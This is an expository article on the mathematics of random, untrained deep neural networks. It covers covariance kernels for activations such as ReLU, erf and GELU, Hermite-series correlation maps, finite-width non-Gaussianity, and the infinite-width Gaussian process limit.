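# Exact solutions for deep random neural networks

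## What a random network is and what counts as solving it

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits the data. A random network is an untrained one whose weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution.

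Training nearly always starts from randomly drawn weights, so the statistics of random networks describe its starting conditions and guide practical choices such as the scale of the initial weights. This is the main motivation for *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023). Bayesian statisticians treat the distribution over weights as a prior, which makes the distribution of the output a prior over functions. In *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021), a network's prior is the distribution of its output before conditioning on any data.

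### The definition

Take an input $x$ with $n_0$ components. A fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ computes

$$z_i^{(1)}(x)=b_i^{(1)}+\sum_{k=1}^{n_0}W_{ik}^{(1)}x_k,\qquad z_i^{(\ell+1)}(x)=b_i^{(\ell+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big),\quad \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

The numbers $z_i^{(\ell)}$ are the preactivations of layer $\ell$, and $z^{(L+1)}$ is the output. The activation function $\phi$ may be ReLU, which is $\max(0,x)$, or a smooth function such as tanh or erf. If $\phi$ is the identity, the network is linear, and its output is a product of random matrices applied to $x$.

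The biases $b$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $C_b$. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $C_W/n$ ($C_W/n_0$ in the first layer). The constants $C_b$ and $C_W$ do not depend on the width. Some papers, such as Nica and Ortmann's *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026), instead use weights of variance one and multiply the sum by $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the network the same distribution.

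The factor $1/n$ keeps the signal at a stable size. Each preactivation is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, so its variance is $n$ times that of a typical term, and the $1/n$ cancels the $n$. Without it, every hidden layer would multiply the variance by something of order $n$, and ten hidden layers of width 1,000 would produce an output variance of order $10^{30}$. The constant $C_W$ makes a finer adjustment for the activation function. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square, so ReLU networks usually have $C_W=2$. Using the normalised ReLU, $\sqrt2\cdot\max(0,x)$, with $C_W=1$ is equivalent.

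### What one might want to know

The *kernel* $K(x,x')$ is the covariance, over the random weights, between the output at $x$ and the output at $x'$. The output has mean zero, so if it were Gaussian, the kernel would determine its whole distribution.

At finite width the output is not Gaussian, so finding the *law of the output at one input*, including its tails, is a separate problem. Lu and Shafto (2022), in *On Connecting Deep Trigonometric Networks with Deep Gaussian Processes*, single out the *joint law at several inputs* as the harder problem, since the outputs at different inputs depend on the same weights. Bayesian prediction requires the joint law because it conditions on the outputs at some inputs to learn about the output at another.

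All of these average over weights. One can also hold the weights fixed and average over inputs, and physicists have names for the two operations: an average over the weights is *annealed*, an average over inputs for one particular network is *quenched*. The two can give very different answers. Take one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, and inputs with independent standard Gaussian components. Let $u_j$ be the $j$-th row of the first weight matrix and $w_j$ the output weights. Averaging over the weights gives an output of zero at every input, because $w_j$ and $-w_j$ are equally likely. Averaging over inputs gives

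$$\mathbb E_X[f(X)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\|u_j\|,$$

which is a different number for every network, and almost never zero. At greater depth no such formula is available in general, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the exact computation "typically intractable". (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) Their algorithms take the weights as given and return an approximation, with a bound on its mean squared error over the draw of the weights.

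### Four senses of "solved"

In the strictest sense, solving a random network means finding an *elementary formula*, one that uses only powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. For example, Lu and Shafto show that the output $f$ of a linear network with one hidden layer of two units and no biases has the Laplace density $e^{-|f|/\kappa}/(2\kappa)$ at an input $x$. Here $\kappa$ is the length of $x$ times the standard deviations of the weights in the two layers.

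With an odd number of hidden units, the same network needs a *special-function formula*. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's formula uses a Bessel function for one hidden layer of any width. For a single output and even widths, this reduces to an exponential times a polynomial in $|f|$. For deeper linear networks they use a Meijer G-function, which is a contour integral of a ratio of Gamma functions. Writing the answer this way is useful even when nobody can do the integral, because Meijer G-functions have many known identities. For example, the moments of the output can be read off from the function's parameters. The function also suits layered networks because the integral of a product of two Meijer G-functions is another Meijer G-function. The proofs in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) rely on this property.

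A *layer recursion* computes a statistic at one layer from statistics of the layer before, rather than giving a formula in $L$. It counts as a solution if every step is explicit. Computing the answer at layer 50 takes fifty applications of the rule, which a computer can do very quickly, but it may take further work to see what happens as the depth grows. The standard example is the kernel at infinite width.

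The weakest sense of solving a network is an *expansion with controlled error*, which consists of a few explicit terms in powers of $1/n$ and a proof that the rest is small. Such expansions are usually written in terms of cumulants. The joint cumulant of random variables $X_1,\dots,X_k$ is the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_k$ in the expansion of $\log\mathbb E[e^{i(t_1X_1+\cdots+t_kX_k)}]$ in powers of $t_1,\dots,t_k$, divided by $i^k$, where $i=\sqrt{-1}$.

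The joint cumulant of one variable is its mean, and that of two variables is their covariance. The fourth cumulant of a single variable $X$ with mean zero is $\mathbb E[X^4]-3\,\mathbb E[X^2]^2$. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their cumulant generating function is a quadratic polynomial, so every cumulant above second order vanishes. The higher cumulants of any other distribution therefore measure how far it is from Gaussian. Hanin proved that in a random network of fixed depth and width $n$, the odd cumulants are zero and the $k$-th cumulant, for even $k$, is at most of order $n^{1-k/2}$. The fourth is therefore at most of order $1/n$, and the sixth at most of order $1/n^2$.

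Nica and Ortmann measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A Gaussian with the right covariance differs from the true law of finitely many units by an amount of order $1/n$, and a correction built from the fourth cumulant reduces this to order $1/n^2$. These bounds are strong for ordinary events but weak for rare ones, whose probabilities may be smaller than the error. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found this weakness when they compared the expansion with their exact law. The true tails get heavier with depth, while the expansion has thin, Gaussian-like tails at every finite order.

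### Why one hidden layer is easy

Fix two inputs $x$ and $x'$. The preactivations $z_j^{(1)}(x)$ and $z_j^{(1)}(x')$ of one hidden unit are linear combinations of the same Gaussian weights and bias, so the pair is exactly bivariate Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

$$K^{(1)}(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n_0}\,x\cdot x'.$$

This needs no large-width argument because, as *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) notes, the preactivation is a Gaussian process at every width when the weights and biases are Gaussian. Different units use different rows of the weight matrix, so their pairs are independent and identically distributed.

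Now multiply the output at $x$ by the output at $x'$ and average over the weights. Apart from the bias term the product contains $n^2$ terms, one for each pair of hidden units $j$ and $k$. Those with $j\neq k$ average to zero, because the output weights are independent with mean zero. The $n$ remaining terms are equal, and each carries a factor $C_W/n$. The width cancels, which leaves

$$K(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal N\big(0,K^{(1)}\big),$$

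where $K^{(1)}$ now stands for the $2\times2$ matrix of variances and covariance at the two inputs. This is one two-dimensional integral, the same for a network with a single hidden unit as for one with a million. For ReLU, erf and some other activations it has an elementary value.

The covariance formula is exact at every width, but the output becomes Gaussian only as the number of hidden units grows, by the central limit theorem. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, works through this calculation for ReLU with biases and concludes that the outputs are jointly normal, which is true only in that limit. The two-unit linear network has exactly the variance that the formula predicts, but its output follows a Laplace distribution.

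### What changes at the second layer

The trouble starts with the preactivations of layer 2, which in a network with one hidden layer are the outputs. Suppose somebody has already drawn the first layer. Each preactivation of the second layer is then a linear combination of fresh Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian again. The argument works at any depth. Given layer $\ell$, the units of layer $\ell+1$ are independent Gaussian processes, all with the same covariance

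$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x')\big).$$

For $\ell\geq1$ this covariance is random because it depends on the parameters drawn for the earlier layers. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin call it the "stochastic metric" in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Its fluctuations cause all of a random network's departure from Gaussian behaviour.

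The units of the layer are uncorrelated because, given $\Sigma$, they are independent with mean zero. They are still dependent, because they all share the same $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma(x,x)$ happens to be large, any two units both tend to be far from zero, so their squares are correlated, and the covariance of the squares equals the variance of $\Sigma(x,x)$. For a normalised ReLU network with one hidden layer of width $n$, no biases and an input scaled so that the outputs have variance one, the variance of $\Sigma(x,x)$ is $5/n$ and the correlation between the squares of two outputs is $5/(2n+15)$. This correlation is one seventh at width 10 and about 0.023 at width 100.

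Radford Neal's thesis, which began the study of infinitely wide networks, states that the outputs are independent because the weights leading into them are. Hanin (2021), *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, corrects this in a footnote, noting that independence holds only in the limit. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, worked out the sign of the dependence. They compare the probability that two units of a layer exceed thresholds $z_1$ and $z_2$ together with the product of the separate probabilities. In layer 1 the two are equal. From layer 2 on, the joint probability is at least as large as the product when the thresholds have the same sign and at most as large when the signs differ. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, the standard rank correlations, are still exactly zero, so neither would detect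 the dependence. In simulations of ReLU networks with two to four hidden layers and 100,000 draws each, the predicted signs appeared in every case, and the effect shrank as the width went from 2 units to 10.

The random covariance also spoils the calculation that made one hidden layer easy. Write $F(G)$ for the one-layer formula applied to a $2\times2$ covariance matrix $G$, that is, $F(G)=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ with $(u,v)\sim\mathcal N(0,G)$. With one hidden layer the kernel is $F(K^{(1)})$, and $K^{(1)}$ is a fixed matrix. With two hidden layers it is

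$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[F(\Sigma^{(2)})\big],$$

an average of $F$ over a random matrix. At infinite width $\Sigma^{(2)}$ settles at its mean, and one simply applies $F$ twice. At finite width the average of $F$ generally differs from $F$ of the average, because $F$ is not linear.

The activation $\phi(x)=x^2$ makes the gap easy to compute. Suppose the network has two hidden layers of width $n$, no biases, and $C_W=1$, and the input gives first-layer preactivations with variance one. At a single input, $F(G)=3G^2$. The mean of $\Sigma^{(2)}$ is 3 and its variance is $96/n$, so the output variance is $3(9+96/n)=27+288/n$. At width 10 this is 55.8, more than twice the infinite-width value of 27.

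The difficulty disappears when $F$ is linear in $G$. This is true for the whole kernel of a linear network and for the variance of a ReLU network at a single input, since ReLU halves the mean square. It is not true for the covariance of a ReLU network at two different inputs. Lu and Shafto find the same division in networks with sine and cosine activations. Averaged over the random features, the finite-width kernel agrees with the limiting kernel for shallow networks, but for deep networks it does so only as the width grows.

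One can still simulate the network exactly. For two inputs, the next layer depends on the previous one only through three numbers, the two variances and the covariance in $\Sigma$. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) uses this to follow a pair of inputs through a network of any width without drawing a weight matrix. At width 1,000, each layer takes 2,000 Gaussian draws instead of a million weights. The rule is exact, but it produces samples, so it doesn't solve the network in any of the four senses above.

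Lu and Shafto note that closed-form covariance functions exist for shallow networks with sigmoidal and ReLU activations, but that the same techniques "do not seem to carry to the deeper networks". For the finite-width kernel, this is because the techniques evaluate $F$ at a known matrix, and from the second layer on the matrix $\Sigma$ is random. How much this matters depends on the quantity being computed, so the remark needs to be tested against each one separately. For a single input, $\Sigma$ is a positive number, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan integrated it out at any depth for linear and ReLU networks without biases. For several inputs, it is a matrix whose moments in deep networks, according to Nica and Ortmann, "are not explicit".

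## Covariance formulas for networks with one hidden layer

For one hidden layer, the only part of the kernel left to compute is the Gaussian average $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ over the preactivations $u$ and $v$ of a hidden unit at the two inputs. Write $q$ and $q'$ for their variances, $c$ for their covariance, $\rho=c/\sqrt{qq'}$ for their correlation, and

$$D_\phi(q,q',c)=\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)].$$

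Neal did not evaluate this integral, which is needed to make predictions with the limiting Gaussian process. It can be evaluated with a different trick for each of the classical activations.

### The error function and the arcsine kernel

Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), took the error function, $\mathrm{erf}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}dt$, whose graph closely resembles that of tanh after rescaling. The method is to insert a parameter $\lambda$, differentiate to get rid of one error function, and integrate back. Let $I(\lambda)=\mathbb E[\mathrm{erf}(\lambda u)\,\mathrm{erf}(v)]$. Then $I(0)=0$, $I(1)$ is the answer, and

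$$I'(\lambda)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\mathbb E\big[u\,e^{-\lambda^2u^2}\,\mathrm{erf}(v)\big].$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda^2u^2}$ times the Gaussian density of $(u,v)$ is another Gaussian density, up to a constant. Under this new density, integration by parts turns the average of $u\,\mathrm{erf}(v)$ into the new covariance of $u$ and $v$ times the average of $\mathrm{erf}'(v)$. That derivative is itself a Gaussian function, so its average is elementary, and

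$$I'(\lambda)=\frac4\pi\cdot\frac{c}{(1+2\lambda^2q)\sqrt{(1+2\lambda^2q)(1+2q')-4\lambda^2c^2}}.$$

The right-hand side is the derivative of $\frac2\pi\arcsin s(\lambda)$, with $s(\lambda)=2\lambda c/\sqrt{(1+2\lambda^2q)(1+2q')}$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the arcsine kernel:

$$D_{\rm erf}=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2c}{\sqrt{(1+2q)(1+2q')}}.$$

*Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (Han, Zandieh and colleagues, 2022) gives the erf formula correctly in a table but omits the 2s under the root in the accompanying text. With $u=v$ and variance one, the version in the text gives $\mathbb E[\mathrm{erf}(u)^2]=1$ instead of about 0.465. A value of 1 is impossible because $\mathrm{erf}^2$ is always below 1.

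When the inputs are so long that $q$ and $q'$ are large, the formula tends to $1-2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Nearly every unit is then saturated at $+1$ or $-1$, and the kernel measures how often a unit has the same sign for both inputs. Williams also compared finite one-input networks with the matching Gaussian process on data drawn from that process. The networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to make similar predictions, though ten were enough for some samples.

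### ReLU, its powers, and the arc-cosine kernels

Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), treated the functions that equal $z^n$ for $z>0$ and zero for $z<0$. These are the step function for $n=0$ and ReLU for $n=1$. Rescaling an input only multiplies the activation by a power of the scale, so the variances factor out and the rest depends on the angle $\theta=\arccos\rho$ alone:

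$$D_n=\frac{(qq')^{n/2}}{2\pi}\,J_n(\theta).$$

To find $J_n$, set both variances to one. Only the quadrant where $u$ and $v$ are both positive contributes, and there the density is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-(u^2+v^2-2uv\cos\theta)/(2\sin^2\theta)\big)$. Now use polar coordinates with a shifted angle, $u=r\cos(\tfrac\psi2+\tfrac\pi4)$ and $v=r\sin(\tfrac\psi2+\tfrac\pi4)$. The product $uv$ becomes $\tfrac12r^2\cos\psi$ and the exponent becomes $-r^2(1-\cos\theta\cos\psi)/(2\sin^2\theta)$. The integral over $r$ is a standard one, and it leaves

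$$J_n(\theta)=n!\,(\sin\theta)^{2n+1}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{\cos^n\psi}{(1-\cos\theta\cos\psi)^{n+1}}\,d\psi.$$

For $n=0$ the integral is $(\pi-\theta)/\sin\theta$. The others need no new integration, because differentiating $1/(1-\cos\theta\cos\psi)$ $n$ times with respect to $\cos\theta$ produces exactly the integrand for $n$, including the factor $n!$. The first three are

$$J_0=\pi-\theta,\qquad J_1=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta,\qquad J_2=3\sin\theta\cos\theta+(\pi-\theta)(1+2\cos^2\theta).$$

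For $n=0$, the weight vectors that have a positive dot product with both inputs fill a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$, so both preactivations are positive with probability $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. This agrees with the limit of the arcsine kernel, since the sign function is twice the step function minus one.

For ReLU, $D=\frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$. Cho and Saul include a factor of 2 in their definition, so their kernel is the one for the normalised ReLU. This kernel preserves the length of an input, and it is zero for opposite inputs because no unit is active at both. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope $A$ for negative inputs, is $A$ times the identity plus $1-A$ times ReLU, so its formula is $(1-A)^2D_{\rm ReLU}+Ac$.

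### Sines, cosines and random Fourier features

If $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, its characteristic function gives $\mathbb E[\cos z]=e^{-s^2/2}$. Since $\cos u\cos v+\sin u\sin v=\cos(u-v)$, and $u-v$ has variance $q+q'-2c$, a layer that contains a cosine and a sine unit for every weight vector has

$$\mathbb E[\cos u\cos v+\sin u\sin v]=e^{-(q+q'-2c)/2}.$$

Without biases, and with weight vectors drawn from $\mathcal N(0,\Lambda)$, the right-hand side is $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(x-x')^{T}\Lambda(x-x')\big)$. This is the squared-exponential kernel, one of the most common choices in Gaussian-process regression. Unlike the arcsine and arc-cosine kernels, it depends on the inputs only through their difference.

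The single activation $\sin t+\cos t$ gives the same kernel without the pairing, because the extra term $\mathbb E[\sin(u+v)]$ is zero. So does $\sqrt2\cos(t+b)$ with a random phase $b$. Its extra term averages to zero whether $b$ is uniform on $[0,\pi]$, as in Lu and Shafto, or on $[0,2\pi]$, as in *Steps Toward Deep Kernel Methods from Infinite Neural Networks* (Hazan and Jaakkola, 2015).

The identity can be used to approximate a kernel. The method draws $n$ weight vectors $\omega_j$, computes the sines and cosines of $\omega_j\cdot x$, and uses the average of $\cos(\omega_j\cdot(x-x'))$ in place of the kernel. Rahimi and Recht introduced this method, now known as random Fourier features. The variance of $\cos z$ is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-s^2})^2$, which is at most one half, so the standard error never exceeds $0.71/\sqrt n$. With a thousand weight vectors, the standard error is about 0.02 or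 less for any input dimension.

The method also works for other kernels that depend only on $x-x'$. By Bochner's theorem, every such covariance function that is continuous and equals one at zero is the characteristic function of some probability distribution, and one draws the weights from that distribution. Hazan and Jaakkola give the example of independent Cauchy weights, which lead to $\exp(-\|x-x'\|_1)$.

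Williams derived the squared-exponential kernel differently, from units of the form $\exp(-\|x-w\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ that respond to the distance between the input and a random centre $w$. The kernel appears only as the distribution of the centres becomes infinitely broad, and in that limit the variance of the output weights must grow without bound, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. Sine and cosine units give the same kernel without this problem.

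### Hermite polynomials and the correlation map

A series expansion replaces these separate tricks with one method. Suppose first that $q=q'=1$, as happens without biases when all inputs have the same suitable length. The normalised Hermite polynomials $h_0=1$, $h_1=t$, $h_2=(t^2-1)/\sqrt2,\dots$ are defined by

$$e^{st-s^2/2}=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{s^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(t).$$

Write this once with $(r,u)$ in place of $(s,t)$ and once with $(s,v)$, multiply the two, and average. The left side becomes $e^{rs\rho}$. Comparing powers of $r$ and $s$ shows that $\mathbb E[h_j(u)h_k(v)]$ equals $\rho^k$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise. Any activation with finite mean square under the Gaussian has an expansion $\phi=\sum_ka_kh_k$ with $a_k=\mathbb E[\phi(u)h_k(u)]$. All the cross terms vanish, so

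$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\sum_{k\ge0}a_k^2\,\rho^k.$$

If $\phi$ has mean square one and the network has no biases, this sum is the correlation of the outputs, written as a function of $\rho$ and called the correlation map $\kappa(\rho)$. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call it the dual activation. For deeper networks at infinite width, applying $\kappa$ once per hidden layer gives the output correlation. The Hermite coefficients also appear in the corrections for finite width.

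For the normalised ReLU, the closed form and the series are

$$\kappa(\rho)=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big)=\frac1\pi+\frac\rho2+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{24\pi}+\frac{\rho^6}{80\pi}+\cdots$$

When two inputs have correlation $\rho=0.5$, the angle between them is $\pi/3$, and the closed form gives an output correlation of $(0.8660+1.0472)/\pi\approx0.609$. The first three terms of the series already give 0.608. Orthogonal inputs produce outputs with correlation $1/\pi\approx0.318$.

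Since every coefficient $a_k^2$ is non-negative, $\kappa$ is increasing and convex for positive $\rho$. For an odd activation such as erf or tanh, there is no constant term and the $a_k^2$ sum to one, so $\kappa(\rho)\le\rho$ for positive $\rho$. The layer therefore either lowers the correlation between positively correlated inputs or leaves it unchanged.

Daniely, Frostig and Singer also note the converse, that every function of this type is the correlation map of some activation. The square roots of the coefficients of $\kappa$, with any choice of signs, are the normalized Hermite coefficients of such an activation, so different signs give different activations with the same map. For example, $e^{t-1}$ and $\sin t+\cos t$ both have $\kappa(\rho)=e^{\rho-1}$, so infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer have the same output distribution with either activation on inputs with preactivation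 variance one.

For inputs of other lengths, the coefficients depend on the variance. With $a_k(q)=\mathbb E[\phi(\sqrt q\,u)h_k(u)]$ for a standard Gaussian $u$, the general formula is

$$D_\phi(q,q',c)=\sum_{k\ge0}a_k(q)\,a_k(q')\,\rho^k.$$

For a homogeneous activation the dependence on $q$ is just a power, which comes out in front of the sum.

The converse does not extend to all lengths at once. Han and colleagues study the kernel $\sqrt{qq'}\,e^{\rho-1}$, which did best in their image-classification tests, and list its activation as unknown. No activation gives this kernel, because the factor $\sqrt{qq'}$ would require the activation to be homogeneous of degree one, meaning two straight lines that meet at zero. The correlation map of any such function has no $\rho^3$ term, but the power series of $e^{\rho-1}$ does.

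### Activations with closed forms, and those without

The table collects the main formulas, with $\theta=\arccos\rho$. The last column is the output correlation for a network without biases when $q=q'=1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

| Activation | $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ | Output correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | $\sqrt{qq'}\,\big[\tfrac2\pi(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta)-\cos\theta\big]$ | 0.718 |
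| Step | $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$ | 0.667 |
| ReLU | $\tfrac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$ | 0.609 |
| Sine plus cosine | $e^{-(q+q'-2c)/2}$ | 0.607 |
| Exponential, $e^t$ | $e^{(q+q'+2c)/2}$ | 0.607 |
| GELU | see below | 0.535 |
| erf | $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin\big(2c/\sqrt{(1+2q)(1+2q')}\big)$ | 0.466 |

GELU, an activation common in language models, is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, extended Williams's method to it. They inserted a parameter into each of the two $\Phi$ factors, derived a differential equation in the parameters and solved it. With $\Delta=(1+q)(1+q')-c^2$, their result can be written

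$$D_{\rm GELU}=c\left[\frac14+\frac1{2\pi}\arctan\frac{c}{\sqrt\Delta}\right]+\frac{c^2+qq'\Delta}{2\pi(1+q)(1+q')\sqrt\Delta}.$$

For ReLU, $C_W=2$ preserves the mean square of the signal whatever its size. GELU is not homogeneous, so the $C_W$ that preserves the mean square depends on the signal's size. From the GELU formula, Tsuchida and colleagues computed that $C_W$ must be about 2.5 if the root mean square is 0.5, 2.2 if it is 1, and 2.0 if it is 5. It approaches the ReLU value for large signals, where the two functions nearly coincide.

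ELU equals $t$ for positive $t$ and $e^t-1$ for negative $t$. It has a covariance formula, but not an elementary one. The exponential shifts the mean of the Gaussian, so the formula includes the probability that two correlated Gaussians with non-zero means are both negative, which is a value of the bivariate normal distribution function. Tsuchida and colleagues supplied the formula as software because it was too long for their main text. They warn that the exponentials can make regression numerically unstable when there are many data points.

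The list compiled by Han and colleagues also contains Gaussian functions, all polynomials, and $e^{-t^2}\sin t$. It does not contain tanh, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, or SiLU, which is $t$ times the logistic function. Nobody has proved that these lack closed forms, but the known methods fail on them. Williams's method, for instance, works because the derivative of erf is Gaussian. The derivative of tanh is not Gaussian, so the first differentiation leaves an integral no easier than the original.

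A standard way round this is to replace the logistic function by $\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{erf}(t/2.402)\big)$, which differs from it by less than 0.01 everywhere. The constant $\tfrac12$ contributes $\tfrac14$ to the covariance and the arcsine kernel supplies the rest:

$$D\approx\frac14+\frac1{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{0.347\,c}{\sqrt{(1+0.347\,q)(1+0.347\,q')}}.$$

One formula often leads to another. Han and colleagues prove, for sufficiently smooth activations, that

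$$\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]=\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\,D_\phi(q,q',c).$$

Their purpose was to compute the neural tangent kernel, which describes training by gradient descent at infinite width and requires the average on the left. The identity also gives another derivation of the arcsine kernel. The derivative of erf is Gaussian, so the average of the product of the two derivatives is $\frac4\pi\big((1+2q)(1+2q')-4c^2\big)^{-1/2}$, and integrating over $c$ gives the arcsine.

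### Computing the covariance when there is no formula

The integral has only two dimensions, so a computer can always evaluate it. The difficulty is that each pair of inputs requires its own integral, and a data set of 60,000 images has 1.8 billion pairs.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, scale all inputs to the same length, so that $D$ depends on only one variance and one correlation. They compute $D$ once on a grid of variances and correlations, then interpolate for each pair of inputs. The amount of integration no longer depends on the size of the data set. For ReLU, their interpolated values agree closely with the arc-cosine formula.

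Han and colleagues offer two methods that accept inputs of any length. Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces the double integral with a weighted sum over an $m\times m$ grid of well-chosen points. In their tests, the error fell exponentially with $m$ for smooth activations such as GELU and erf, but only as a power of $m$ for ReLU and the absolute value, which have a kink. The second method cuts off the Hermite expansion at degree $m$. It was more accurate than averaging over random weight vectors for the same computing time, for all six activations they tried on 1,000 random inputs in 256 dimensions.

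The proven error bounds are much larger than the actual errors. For ReLU and inputs of length one, the bound at degree $m$ is $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 0.58 at degree 6. The actual error at that degree is the sum of the omitted terms, which is less than 0.003 by the series above.

The truncated expansion also makes large data sets manageable. A polynomial in $\rho$ is an inner product of explicit feature vectors, and random projections (sketches) can compress these vectors without forming them in full. Han and colleagues report that this made computing the tangent kernel of a five-layer convolutional network on the image data set CIFAR-10 106 times faster, reducing the time from about 151 GPU hours to 1.4. But the exact kernel classified 86–87% of test images correctly, and the best sketched kernel 78%. An exact kernel computed on only 20,000 images reached 77% in 16.8 hours, so at similar accuracy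 the speedup is about twelvefold.

Some properties of the kernel can be proved without computing its values. In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) study the kernel's function space, which consists of the functions that regression with the kernel can produce, together with their limits. They consider activations that are smooth except possibly at zero, inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere, and networks with Gaussian biases. Let $s$ be the order of the activation's lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero, which is 1 for ReLU and 2 for the standard ELU. They prove that the space consists of the functions with $d/2+s+1/2$ square-integrable derivatives. For tanh, the logistic function, GELU and SiLU, which are smooth everywhere, every function in the space has square-integrable derivatives of all orders. The theorem covers tanh, whose kernel has no known formula, and ELU, whose kernel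 has an unwieldy one.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher showed in 2018 that the arc-cosine form for ReLU and the step function holds for every rotationally invariant weight distribution, meaning one that gives the same probability to a weight vector and to any rotation of it. Hazan and Jaakkola's 2015 statement that these kernels have no analytic solution for non-Gaussian weights is therefore too strong for these two activation functions.

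The proof is short. A rotationally invariant vector is $w=Rs$, where $s$ is a uniformly random direction and the length $R$ is independent of $s$. If the activation is homogeneous of degree $n$, then

$$\mathbb E[\phi(w\cdot x)\phi(w\cdot x')]=\mathbb E[R^{2n}]\;\mathbb E[\phi(s\cdot x)\phi(s\cdot x')].$$

The second factor is the same for every such distribution, including the Gaussian. Changing the distribution therefore only multiplies the kernel by a constant, and for ReLU this constant is the variance of a single weight. The result holds exactly for every input dimension.

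The covariance formula requires a homogeneous activation, which excludes erf, GELU and tanh. It also requires $\mathbb E[R^{2n}]$ to be finite, which for ReLU rules out weights with infinite variance. If the hidden units have biases, the vector of weights and bias together must be rotationally invariant.

The Gaussian is the only rotationally invariant distribution with independent components, so the formula fails for independent weights of any other kind. For example, let the inputs be the orthogonal vectors $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(0,1)$, and let each weight be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For ReLU the product of the activations is 1 when both weights are positive and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is $1/4$, whereas the arc-cosine formula gives $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$. The discrepancy shrinks when the inputs have many components of similar size, because the preactivations are then nearly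 Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

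## Applying the one-layer formula repeatedly at infinite width

The covariance $\Sigma$ of a deep layer is random because it is an average over finitely many units of the layer below. As the width goes to infinity, this average becomes deterministic, so the two-dimensional integral for one hidden layer can be applied repeatedly to reach any depth.

### The Gaussian process limit

Fix a finite set of inputs and a depth $L$, and let the width $n$ grow. The first-layer covariance $K^{(1)}$ is a fixed matrix at any width. Now suppose that $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is close to some fixed matrix $K^{(\ell)}$. Given $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, the $n$ units of layer $\ell$ are independent draws from the same Gaussian, and $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is an average over them, so it differs from its conditional mean by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. That mean is the one-layer formula applied to $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. The formula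 is continuous, so the result is close to the same formula applied to $K^{(\ell)}$. By induction every layer's covariance settles to a fixed matrix, given by

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,D_\phi\big(K^{(\ell)}(x,x),\,K^{(\ell)}(x',x'),\,K^{(\ell)}(x,x')\big),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

Given $\Sigma^{(L+1)}$, the output is exactly Gaussian. As the width tends to infinity, $\Sigma^{(L+1)}$ tends to $K^{(L+1)}$, so the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with covariance $K^{(L+1)}$. The network therefore becomes a Gaussian process.

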